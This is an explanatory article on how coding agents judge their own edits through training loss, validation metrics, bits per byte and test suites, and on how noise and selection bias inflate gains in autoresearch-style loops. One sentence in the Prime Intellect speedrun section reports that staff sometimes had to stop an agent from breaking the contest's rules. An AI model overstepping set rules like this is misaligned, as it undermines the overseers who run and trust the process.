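# Training Losses and Validation Metrics as Feedback for AI Agents, and Where They Become Unreliable

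## The signals an agent can use to judge its own edits

In programming, an AI agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and acts on the output over many steps without a person directing each one. People now give such agents a working program and ask them to improve it. The agent changes something, measures the result, keeps the change if the measurement improved, and tries again. The measurement is usually a loss or an accuracy if the program trains a machine-learning model, and usually a set of tests if it is ordinary software.

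*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent partly as one that decides how to assess the effects of its own changes. This matters more when no person reviews each edit, because a reviewer can often see that a lower number came from a silly change. An agent that tries an edit every five minutes tries 96 in an eight-hour night, and hardly anyone will read that many code changes as they happen, so the agent needs a signal it can get by running a program.

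Not every task gives an agent a signal for judging its edits. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, gives three conditions for a task that an AI system can practise: the system can start afresh, it can make many attempts, and an automated process can reward each one. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that it helps if the score ranks many solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them. He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but once somebody has written good test cases, checking a solution takes seconds. Labelled data work the same way, because people label the examples once and the agent can check its work against those labels hundreds of times.

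### One spam filter, measured four ways

Suppose a company has 10,000 emails that its staff have marked as spam or not spam, and it asks an agent to improve the program that trains its spam filter. Before the agent starts, someone shuffles the emails and splits them into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

The filter reads a message and outputs a probability that it is spam. Training adjusts the filter's internal numbers to reduce a quantity called the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the right answer. If the filter gave the right answer a probability of 90%, the loss on that message is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one. The **training loss** is the average over the 8,000 messages that the filter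 learns from.

A **validation metric** is a score on the 1,000 validation messages, which the training procedure never uses. It might be cross-entropy again, or the share of messages that the filter sorts correctly. After each edit, the agent retrains the filter, scores it on these messages and decides whether to keep the edit. The validation messages therefore affect the final program, but only by influencing which edits the agent keeps.

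The last 1,000 messages are the **held-out test set**. Neither the agent nor the selection procedure uses them until the search is over. If the winning filter correctly sorts 98.5% of the validation messages and 97.1% of the test messages, the 1.4-point difference is the validation-test gap, and 97.1% is the fairer estimate of how the filter will do on new mail.

Some datasets come without a designated validation set. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2019) used a standard collection of about a billion words split into 100 pieces, 99 of them for training. Researchers had long divided the remaining piece into 50 smaller ones and tested on the first. None of these was designated for validation, so the team used the second.

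A **test suite** is a set of programs that check whether software gives the required outputs, and each check ends in pass or fail. For the spam filter, one test might feed in an empty message and require that nothing crashes, and another might require that a message from the payroll department reaches the inbox. The agent normally runs these tests throughout its work, although a team can keep some back until the end. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, describes a basic check that such tests must fail on the broken version of the code and pass on the repaired one. Even then, as Zhou and colleagues note, a passing test covers only selected behaviour. If nobody wrote a test for attachments, the filter can pass the whole suite while mishandling every attachment.

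### Why a falling training loss can mean memorisation

An edit could turn the spam filter into a lookup table that stores all 8,000 training messages with their labels and guesses at random on any other message. The filter would then have zero training loss but would classify new mail no better than chance.

Training accuracy can be the same for a network that has learned to recognise objects and one that has learned nothing useful. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When they replaced every training label with a random one, so that nothing in the training data could help with new images, and kept the training settings the same, the network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. It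 scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, but scored between 85.75% and 89.31% on the test images, depending on the settings.

The same researchers then corrupted only some of the labels, varying the proportion. Training error was zero every time, while test error climbed towards 90% as the share of random labels rose. An agent watching only the training error could not have told these runs apart. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that independently trained networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels gave substantially different answers on images they had not seen.

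The training loss is still useful. If it doesn't fall, something in the program is probably broken, and the agent finds that out early and with little compute. Memorisation also takes repetition. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the networks began to fit the random labels only after several passes through the data, so the loss on text a model is seeing for the first time is much closer to a validation loss. But an agent that can edit the training program can usually change how often the model sees each example, so it cannot rely on the training loss staying close to a validation loss.

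### From loss per token to bits per byte

Language models also train on cross-entropy, with one complication. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they give a probability to every token that could come next. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave the token that actually came at position i the probability pᵢ, the total loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

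and the loss per token is L divided by N. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A loss of 3.0 nats per token means that the model was, on average, about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens (e³ ≈ 20). Researchers call this second figure the perplexity.

The complication is that N, the number of tokens, depends on the tokenizer, which splits the text, and an agent may well edit the tokenizer. Splitting the text more finely produces more tokens, each easier to guess, so the loss per token can fall even when the model predicts the text no better. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model is given text in a script it has never seen. The tokenizer breaks the text into tiny units, which raises the token count and makes the perplexity misleadingly low for a language the model does not know.

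The number of bytes in a text, by contrast, belongs to the text. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text, roughly one per letter in English.) Choe and colleagues base the conversion on the observation that a text holds the same amount of information however anyone cuts it up. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens, and by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to turn nats into bits, gives

bits per byte = L ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes) = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

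*Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula, computed on 18,523 held-out documents. The result is the number of bits per byte that an ideal compressor would need to encode the text using the model's predictions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 3.0 nats | 3.3 nats |
| Bytes per token | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Tokens in the text | 238,095 | 208,333 |
| Total loss | 714,286 nats | 687,500 nats |
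| Bits per byte | 1.03 | 0.99 |

Model B has the higher loss per token but predicts the text better. Each prediction is harder, but it makes about 30,000 fewer of them. An agent that judged the models by loss per token would have rejected Model B.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public contest, Parameter Golf, to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed the entries in a paper also titled *Parameter Golf*. The starting tokenizer had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and averaged about 2.4 bytes per token; a popular replacement had 8,192 and averaged about 3.7. The swap would have cut bits per byte by 35% if the loss per token had stayed the same, but longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rose and the real gain was smaller. When the tokenizer and the text both stay fixed, loss per token and bits per byte differ only by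 a constant factor and always rank models the same way.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many researchers call it independent. They scored untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over all tokens, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy was 22.95% at every vocabulary size, while bits per byte on the correct answers ranged from 4.34 to 10.00, so the tokenizer alone can give one model a better bits-per-byte score than another. They also compared trained models that used one network design with 85 different tokenizers, and found only weak correlations between bits per byte and task scores: −0.30 on school mathematics problems and +0.02 on a grammar benchmark. (A strong link would be close to −1, since lower bits per byte is better.) Noise in the task scores explains some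 of that weakness, though the grammar benchmark was the least noisy of the four they tried. The comparison of Models A and B therefore supports the claim that B encodes this text in fewer bits, but it does not establish which model would answer questions better.

### What makes a number verifiable

When an agent works alone, a number it reports is verifiable if anyone with the same model, data and scoring program can recompute it without relying on the agent's word. If the agent ends its work with the sentence "validation loss improved to 0.081", that is a claim until the company runs its own scoring script on the saved filter and gets 0.081. Retraining the filter from scratch would not reproduce the number exactly, because different random numbers in training produce a slightly different filter.

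Even when a score can be checked, it may not have been. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found a usable score for 1,478 Parameter Golf entries. OpenAI had verified 61 of these, and the other 1,417 were taken from the participants' submissions. The best verified score was 1.058 bits per byte. A few participants reported scores below 1.0, but none of those had been verified.

Karpathy and Wei use "verifiable" more broadly, for tasks where an automatic check can stand in for a judgment of quality. Wei's conditions include a check that is "as tightly correlated to the solution quality as possible". That correlation is desirable, but it is separate from whether anyone can recompute the result. For example, anyone can count the exclamation marks in an email, but the count is a poor spam score.

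### Three questions about any score

A score can mislead an agent because of a bug in the scoring program or a less obvious change in the scoring procedure. Early Parameter Golf entries cut the validation text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the model had almost no preceding text when predicting the start of a block. Some participants switched to overlapping blocks, which gave each scored token 960 tokens of context. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, this lowered the score by 0.032 without any change to the model. For comparison, the verified record fell by 0.166 over the whole contest. Both scoring methods are defensible, but an agent that compares a score from one with a score from the other will mistake the difference for an improvement made by its latest edit.

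Even a bug-free scoring program can give a good score that would not hold on fresh data. The model may have seen the validation data in training, or the agent may have tried so many edits that the best one won partly by chance. Paudel and Sheshappanavar set aside 48 entries with scores below 0.9, low enough that they suspected validation data had leaked into the models, though they did not prove leakage in each case. Recomputing a leaked score gives the same number, so only a test on data that played no part in training or selection can expose the problem.

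**Does it measure the goal?** Nearly every score is a **proxy**, something people measure in place of what they care about. The company wants its staff to get the mail they need and be spared the rest. Accuracy counts a blocked invoice and an admitted lottery scam as one error each, though the blocked invoice surely matters more to the company. A filter could reach 98.5% accuracy, maintain it on next month's mail, and still be worse than the old one because its few mistakes fall on invoices. The Qwen Team makes the same point about software tests and all other automatic checks, which approximate what the user intended but never fully capture it.

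Even a carefully measured pretraining loss can miss improvements in a large language model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the losses OpenAI has published for 13 of its models on one fixed set of held-out data from its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should adopt this kind of measure to compare their progress. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research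 tool and notes that it does not depend on that later stage. This is not a problem for an agent improving pretraining, the first stage. But an agent asked to make the finished assistant better at mathematics could discard a real improvement in the later stage if it relied on pretraining loss, which would not change.

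## Running the loop of edit, measure, and keep or discard

In March 2026 Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small program that lets an agent work on pretraining by itself overnight. The agent runs an **edit loop** in which it makes a change, measures the result, and keeps or discards the change. According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which applies the same pattern to transcripts of Quran recitation, people now call this the "Karpathy loop".

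### One night of autoresearch

The setup relies on three files. The first, `prepare.py`, stays the same throughout. It downloads the training data, trains the tokenizer and contains the code that computes the score. The agent edits only `train.py`, which has about 630 lines and contains the model, the training loop and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers). A person writes `program.md`, a page of instructions in plain English. In his launch post, reproduced on the website Garry's List, Karpathy suggests comparing how much progress agents make under different instructions.

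The agent keeps its work on a separate branch in git, the system that programmers use to record versions of their code. It begins by running the program unchanged, to get a baseline score. The steps below come from the instruction file of a version of *autoresearch* for Apple computers:

1. The agent looks at the current version of the code, picks an idea and edits `train.py`.
2. It commits the edit, which means that git saves this version.
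3. It runs the program, which trains a new model from scratch for five minutes and then computes its validation bits per byte. Lower is better.
4. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message and attempts a repair, but gives up after a few failures.
5. It adds a line to a log, with the version, the score, the memory used, a short description, and the word "keep", "discard" or "crash".
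6. If it keeps the edit, the next one builds on it. If not, the agent resets the code to where it was before.

Under these instructions, the agent must never stop to ask whether to continue, because the person may be asleep. If it runs out of ideas, it should reread the files, combine earlier near-misses or try something more radical.

For the company's spam filter, a log of five edits might look like this (the numbers are invented):

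| | Edit | Validation loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | 0.0920 | keep |
| 1 | Give the filter the sender's address | 0.0880 | keep |
| 2 | Double the size of the network | 0.0893 | discard |
| 3 | Switch off random parts of the network during training | 0.0891 | discard |
| 4 | Read attachments as well | none | crash |
| 5 | Delete a text-cleaning step | 0.0880 | keep |

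Edits 2 and 3 both beat the baseline, but the agent compares them with the best score so far, which edit 1 had already lowered to 0.0880. Edit 5 leaves the score unchanged and shortens the program, so the agent keeps it.

### What each design choice costs

With a single score, the agent can decide on every edit without asking anyone, but anything the score leaves out gets no weight unless the instructions put it back. Bits per byte takes no account of how much memory a program needs or how messy its code has become. The instructions therefore allow some extra memory for a meaningful gain and ask the agent to prefer simple code. An improvement of 0.001 that adds 20 lines of awkward code is probably not worth keeping, while the same improvement from deleting code is. This leaves part of the decision to the agent's taste, so two agents with the same scores in front of them could keep different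 edits. The preference makes sense over a long run, though, because every kept edit becomes part of the program that the agent has to understand next time. (Whether bits per byte is the right thing to lower in the first place is a separate matter.)

The five-minute limit makes edits comparable even when the agent changes the model's size or the amount of text the model processes at once. Karpathy acknowledges that people with different computers can't compare their results, because a faster machine fits more training into five minutes. Scores can differ even on the same type of chip. *AutoScientists* (2026), which put teams of agents on the same task, lists a starting score of 0.998 bits per byte, but the unmodified program scored 0.99476 in the team's own run. That difference of about 0.003 is three times the gain from one edit the agents later kept.

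A short time budget also favours changes that improve results early. A large model may eventually outperform a small one but need far longer to do so, and an agent that stops every run at five minutes will discard it. Karpathy's default model has a depth of 8, meaning eight layers. According to the notes for the Apple version of *autoresearch*, a depth of 4 typically does better because the smaller model gets through more training steps in the time. With an hour per run, the deeper model might well do better.

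A time limit also favors edits that only make the program faster, because they leave time for more training. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes one agent that found a bottleneck in the code for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to others in the text. Removing such a bottleneck helps anyone training under a time limit, but the benefit would not show up in a comparison at equal numbers of training steps.

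Restricting the agent to one file keeps its changes small enough for a person to review, but it also rules out improvements such as different training text or an additional software package. The agent also cannot edit the tokenizer, so the conversion to bytes matters only when a person retrains the tokenizer with a different vocabulary, as Karpathy suggests for smaller computers.

### From depth 12 to depth 24

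Karpathy then ran autoresearch for longer on nanochat, his larger project for training small chat models. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The agent made these changes on a depth-12 model, and Karpathy applied all 20 to a depth-24 model. Nanochat's public leaderboard records how long it takes to train a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), that time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%.

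This is better evidence than the falling validation loss the agent had been following. Karpathy had already tuned nanochat by hand, so it was not an easy target. The agent did not use the larger model in its search, and the leaderboard defines "as capable as GPT-2" by a score on a set of standard tasks, so the gain held on both a different model and a different measure. But the 11% is the combined effect of the 20 changes. Some of them may have done nothing at depth 24, and a few might even have done slight harm that the others outweighed.

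Karpathy later described a second round that cut the time further, to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model, and it found changes to the model's architecture as well as new settings.

### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

In the speedrun, competitors try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips, whereas autoresearch fixes the time and measures the loss. Each new record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed.

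METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records in April. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speed-up. Four of them are credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate on a scale that runs up to "breakthrough". One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

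METR is right to be cautious about these four cases. A few recent human records picked at random would look much the same, the list omits failed attempts, and nobody has disclosed how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

In July, METR (2026) published a more direct test. Agents built on six different models each started from record 78 and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. When METR reran the resulting programs, the apparent gains from the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model to calculate that a 1% gain takes very roughly 16 hours of human work, so these two agents each did the equivalent of two or three days' work.

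The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The agents' gains are much smaller than Karpathy's 11%, but the starting points were very different. By record 78, people had been competing for nearly two years to make the run faster, and agents had already contributed to some of the records.

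Agents have done better on another track of the contest, which allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings and counts training steps instead of seconds. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents ran on the company's idle computers for two weeks in the spring. They completed about 10,000 training runs, and one of them reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

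The lead did not last. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 153 agent runs with 18 newer and older models, puts the human record at 2,600 steps. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, started at 3,290 steps, had got only to 3,010 after the first 24 hours, and eventually reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record.

Over the two weeks of runs, the agents produced the record by adjusting settings and combining other people's published methods, both of which they did well. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Staff also intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules.

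The agents kept adding components and seldom tried removing any. When the company had one agent remove components one at a time and retune what remained, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the earlier additions had become harmful. An edit that helped when the agent kept it can stop helping after later edits, and the basic loop doesn't retest it. Autoresearch's preference for deleting code addresses part of this problem, but only if the agent thinks of deleting the right code.

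### Four rules for choosing what to edit next

Autoresearch always builds on the best program it has found. Other agents choose differently, but nearly all of them fit the same outline:

```
tried = the original program and its score
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = CHOOSE(tried)
    child  = the agent's edit of parent
    score  = measure(child)
    add child and score to tried
return the best-scoring program in tried
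```

The strategies differ in the line marked CHOOSE.

| Strategy | Which program the next edit starts from | What the score decides during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | The latest one, even if it got worse | Nothing; it only picks the winner at the end |
| Best-so-far (autoresearch) | The one with the best score | Whether each edit survives |
| Tree search (AIDE) | A blank page, a broken program, or the best working one | Which working program to improve |
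| Evolutionary search (AIRA2) | A random draw that favours high ranks, sometimes of two programs | How likely each program is to be a parent |

*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) arranges the programs in a tree, where each branch is an attempt to change the program above it. The agent first drafts several complete programs from scratch. For the spam filter, one draft might count suspicious words and another might train a neural network. After that, the agent either debugs a broken program or improves a working one. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes how the agent chooses. A random draw decides between debugging and improving. To debug, the agent picks a broken program at random, as long as it isn't already the result of too many repairs, and to improve, it always picks the best working program.

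So AIDE is also greedy once it has its initial drafts, but it adds a choice of starting points and a way to rescue good ideas with buggy code. Each improvement makes exactly one change, so that any difference in score can be attributed to that change.

On MLE-bench, a set of competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of attempts with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while two other agents using the same model won them in 4.4% and 0.8%. The agents also had different tools and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of AIDE's lead came from its tree search.

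Evolutionary search keeps a whole population of programs in play. In *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which also deals with noisy scores, the system sorts N programs by score, gives the best one rank 1, and picks program i as a parent with probability

p(i) = (N − rᵢ + 1)^(1/T) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all N programs

where rᵢ is the program's rank and T, the "temperature", sets how adventurous the search is. With four programs and T = 1, the probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. At T = 0.5 they become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%, and as T approaches zero the search always picks the best, like autoresearch. The formula uses ranks because scores come in such different sizes: a gap of 0.004 may be large for a loss and trivial for a percentage. Sometimes the system picks two parents and asks the agent to combine them, a step called crossover.

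### Edits that help only together

In the invented log, the agent tried a larger network and dropout separately, and discarded both. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which makes memorisation harder. Suppose the larger network did worse because it memorised more of the 8,000 training messages, and dropout did worse because it held back a small network that was hardly memorising anything. Together they might give a loss of 0.0850, lower than any in the log. An agent following the best-so-far rule will miss this combination, because it tests each edit on a program that lacks the other.

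Similarly, Prime Intellect's agents in the speedrun often kept the old learning rate when they tried a new optimizer. The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the model is, and different optimizers need different rates. The new optimizer then scored badly, and the agent dropped it. Prime Intellect suspects that some of the ideas dropped this way were good.

A linear chain would keep the larger network despite its worse score and might add dropout next, but it would also keep and build on every bad edit. In an evolutionary search, the larger network stays in the population with a low rank, and it may later become a parent or be combined with the dropout version by crossover. AIDE would probably miss the combination of a larger network and dropout unless one of its drafts started with a large network, since it improves only the best program and makes one change at a time.

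Autoresearch agents can put two changes into a single edit, and their instructions encourage them to combine near-misses, but they can't test every combination. Karpathy's agent discarded about 680 edits, which form more than 230,000 pairs. Testing every pair at twelve runs an hour would take over two years.

### How much the choice of strategy matters

Greedy search still does surprisingly well. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents, including autoresearch and AIDE, on 18 machine-learning tasks. Every agent used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, and could measure 100 edits per attempt, so the remaining differences came mainly from the search. The researchers chose each winner by its validation score and then scored it once on a held-out test set.

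On average, autoresearch improved the test score by 0.192 of the distance between the worst and best possible values. The second version of The AI Scientist, a much more elaborate tree-search agent, improved it by 0.193. AIDE and an evolutionary agent ranked in the middle, and another sophisticated tree-search agent ranked last.

The averages don't show how results differed between tasks. Autoresearch did best where many small edits helped and stalled where most edits failed. Zou and colleagues therefore built an agent that starts greedily and switches to several branches when it stops improving, and it beat all six other agents. They designed it after seeing how those agents behaved on the same tasks, and they call the support for their explanation preliminary.

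Another reason to keep more than one candidate is that the best program may not be the best one to edit. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) studied this using AI agents as the programs to be improved. The same process modified each program three times, across four groups of four programs. The program with the highest test score did not lead to the largest average improvement in any group. This is weak evidence against greedy search, because even if score and improvement were unrelated, the same result would occur about a third of the time. A high scorer also has less room to improve, so a smaller gain may still produce the best final program.

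A better rule for choosing parents does not help much if every edit adjusts the same setting, and an agent's edits tend to become less varied over time. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) reports that autoresearch agents explore widely for about 60 iterations, trying changes to the optimizer, the architecture and the length of text the model reads, and then concentrate on fewer kinds of change.

It also costs far more to test an idea than to come up with one. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) gave a language model pairs of proposed changes, only one of which had improved the score, and asked it to pick the better one without running either. It was right on 79.5% of the pairs where it reached a consistent verdict, but it was much less reliable on changes from late in a search.

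Their remedy is to have the agent propose several ideas, compare them with similar past attempts, and run only the most promising. Across 4,000 training runs on three tasks, including nanochat, this gave better final scores than the ordinary loop for the same number of runs.

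## Telling a real improvement from noise

In the spam filter's log, edit 2 gave a validation loss of 0.0893 and edit 3 gave 0.0891. If the agent trained both filters again with different random numbers, edit 2 might well have the lower loss. Every score combines the program's real quality with some error, and the agent can't tell how much is error. An agent that keeps whatever scores best will therefore keep some edits that scored well only by chance, along with edits that help.

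### Where the noise comes from

Neural-network training uses random numbers, for example to set the network's starting values and to shuffle the data. The computer generates them from a number called the seed, and **seed noise** is the variation in the score when the same program runs with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed only the seed. The scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggested, because that error bar accounts only for the choice of test questions. The team had previously compared training recipes without testing their assumption that the same recipe would score the same twice.

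A validation set is also only a sample. If a filter sorts a share p of n messages correctly, the typical error in that share is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 98.5% of 1,000 messages this comes to 0.4 percentage points, so the same filter could easily score 98.1% or 98.9% on another 1,000 messages. Halving the error takes four times as many labelled messages. If every edit is tested on the same messages, much of this error cancels out when the agent compares two edits. If the program draws a new validation set each time, one edit can score higher than another because its messages were easier.

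When runs have a time limit, the computer's speed also affects the score. If another job slows the machine by 3% during one of autoresearch's five-minute runs, the model gets about 3% fewer training steps, and its score worsens for a reason unrelated to the edit. The speedrun's optimizer track avoids this by counting steps instead of time, but then it doesn't penalize edits that make each step slower.

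The noise is often larger when an agent's job is to improve another agent, because a language model can act differently each time it attempts a task. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports three runs of an unchanged robot-controlling agent on 51 tasks. The agent passed 30, 30 and 31 of them, but 20 tasks changed from pass to fail or back between runs.

Finally, the scoring code may have a bug. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a case from a Kaggle competition to predict which of two chatbots would win a comparison, or whether they would tie. One agent's program stored the right answers as words, such as "winner_model_a", but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. No answers matched, so the function returned a loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the predictions were. The search ranked this unremarkable program first, and no later edit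 could improve on its score.

Running that program again with other seeds would not have exposed the bug, because it would have returned zero every time. A better test is to score predictions whose loss can be worked out by hand. For example, a model that gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third should have a loss of ln 3, about 1.10. If the program returns anything else, it has a bug.

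### A hundred edits that do nothing

Suppose an agent scores 100 edits once each, and none of them changes how good the program is. Seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte, so about two thirds of the scores fall within 0.001 of the average. Some edits will score well only because of their seeds, and the agent will pick the one with the best score.

If the noise is normally distributed, the best of K scores will be too high by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations when K is 10, 2.5 when K is 100 and 3.2 when K is 1,000. The best of the 100 useless edits therefore looks about 0.0025 better than it is, an effect called **selection bias** or the winner's curse. Autoresearch may keep an edit that gains only 0.001, which is less than half of that error.

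Real edits do differ in quality, so a winner usually owes something to merit as well. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much. If the true effects of the edits have a standard deviation of s and the noise has a standard deviation of e, then in the simplest version of their model

real share of the winner's lead = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

where the lead is the winner's measured advantage over the average edit. If s and e are both 0.001, the best of 100 edits looks about 0.0035 better than the average edit, and half of that is real. If the true effects vary by only 0.0003, about 8% is real.

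An edit that is truly better than the average edit may still not be an improvement, because the average edit often does harm. Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions and tested every rewrite on 600 questions not used for selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

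Suppose an edit makes the program worse by 0.001, and the noise in the comparison is also 0.001. The edit will still look like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases the logged gain will average about 0.0005.

### How false gains build up in a loop

Under the best-so-far rule, if no edit has any effect, the first still has a one-in-two chance of beating the baseline, the second a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 100 edits these chances add up to about 4.2, so the log will contain about four edits marked "keep", each with a lower loss than the last, which will look like slow, steady progress. For 700 useless edits, the total is about six. Karpathy's agent found 20 helpful changes in about 700 experiments on nanochat, so if it followed this rule, luck alone is unlikely to explain all of them.

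The lucky record then makes the agent reject real improvements. If the best score on record is 0.0025 too good, an edit with a real gain of 0.001 needs another 0.0015 of luck to beat it, which happens about one time in 15. The agent will discard such an edit the other 14 times and may appear to have run out of ideas. Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in. Their results are consistent with lock-in, though they did not isolate the cause.

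An agent can avoid this barrier by scoring the current program again before each comparison. But then each useless edit has an even chance of scoring better, so the agent keeps about 50 of the 100. The gains measured at those steps would add up to about 0.056 bits per byte, all of it false. *AutoScientists* describes a related problem, "champion pollution", in which one mistaken promotion gives a bad baseline to all the agents building on a shared program.

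Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured this build-up in methods that improve an agent by editing its written instructions while the language model stays the same. In 16 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the editing loop tested each version once, and its scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers tested every version eight times on the same tasks, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

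Some of the proposed instructions were good, since the best of 100 for each task beat what luck alone would produce by about 3 points. But a single attempt per task identified the better of two instructions only 49.7% of the time, so the loop's choices were no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues note that their results may not apply to searches over programs with a steadier numerical score, where other teams have accumulated real gains.

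False gains do not always make the final program worse. *PACE* (2026) tested loops that kept every apparent improvement, which accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. It rechecked these edits with the model's randomness switched off and found that 72% to 100% were not improvements. The smallest of the three models lost about 5 points of accuracy from the process, while the largest lost none.

More validation data reduces the exaggeration. In a study whose design Hu and Tang fixed in advance, loops that used 16 questions for selection ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also produced better instructions for sorting questions by type, but made no clear difference on school mathematics. Hu and Tang saw the same exaggeration in GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. With 16 validation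 questions, GEPA reported an improvement of 18.8 points in classifying bank customers' requests, when the real improvement was about 1.2 points.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To find out whether one edit really helped, the agent can run both versions several times with different seeds and compare the averages. Zeng and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of runs per version:

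N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ real difference)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For a difference of one standard deviation, N is 15.7, which rounds up to 16 runs of each version.

| Real difference, if seed noise is 0.001 | Runs of each version | Time at five minutes a run, both versions |
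|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 0.001 | 16 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.0005 | 63 | 10½ hours |
| 0.00025 | 252 | 42 hours |

The formula assumes that the agent knows the size of the noise, so it is a little optimistic with only four runs. An agent that can make 96 runs in a night would need a third of them to test one edit with a gain of 0.001, so it can't test every edit this way. An edit with half that gain would need more runs than the agent can make in a night.

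The same formula applies to comparisons between agents. Zeng and colleagues looked at 171 published results for methods that improve agents. The typical new method beat its strongest rival by 3.4 points. Confirming a difference of that size would take 5 to 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark. Only 6 of the 171 results averaged more than one run of the method.

### Were the Kaggle agents overfitting?

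*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) tested several agents, including AIDE, on 22 of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. Each agent had 24 hours to write and improve programs, and submitted the one with the best validation score. The best agent won medals in just under 48% of its attempts. If each agent had instead submitted whichever of its programs had the best test score, the agents' medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher.

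So the agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. When the researchers let the agents use test scores throughout the search, the evolutionary agent and a tree-search agent did no better than when they used test scores only for the final choice. For the greedy agents, using test scores only for the final choice closed more than 60% of the gap. Submitting the top three programs by validation score and counting the best one raised medal rates by about 10 points.

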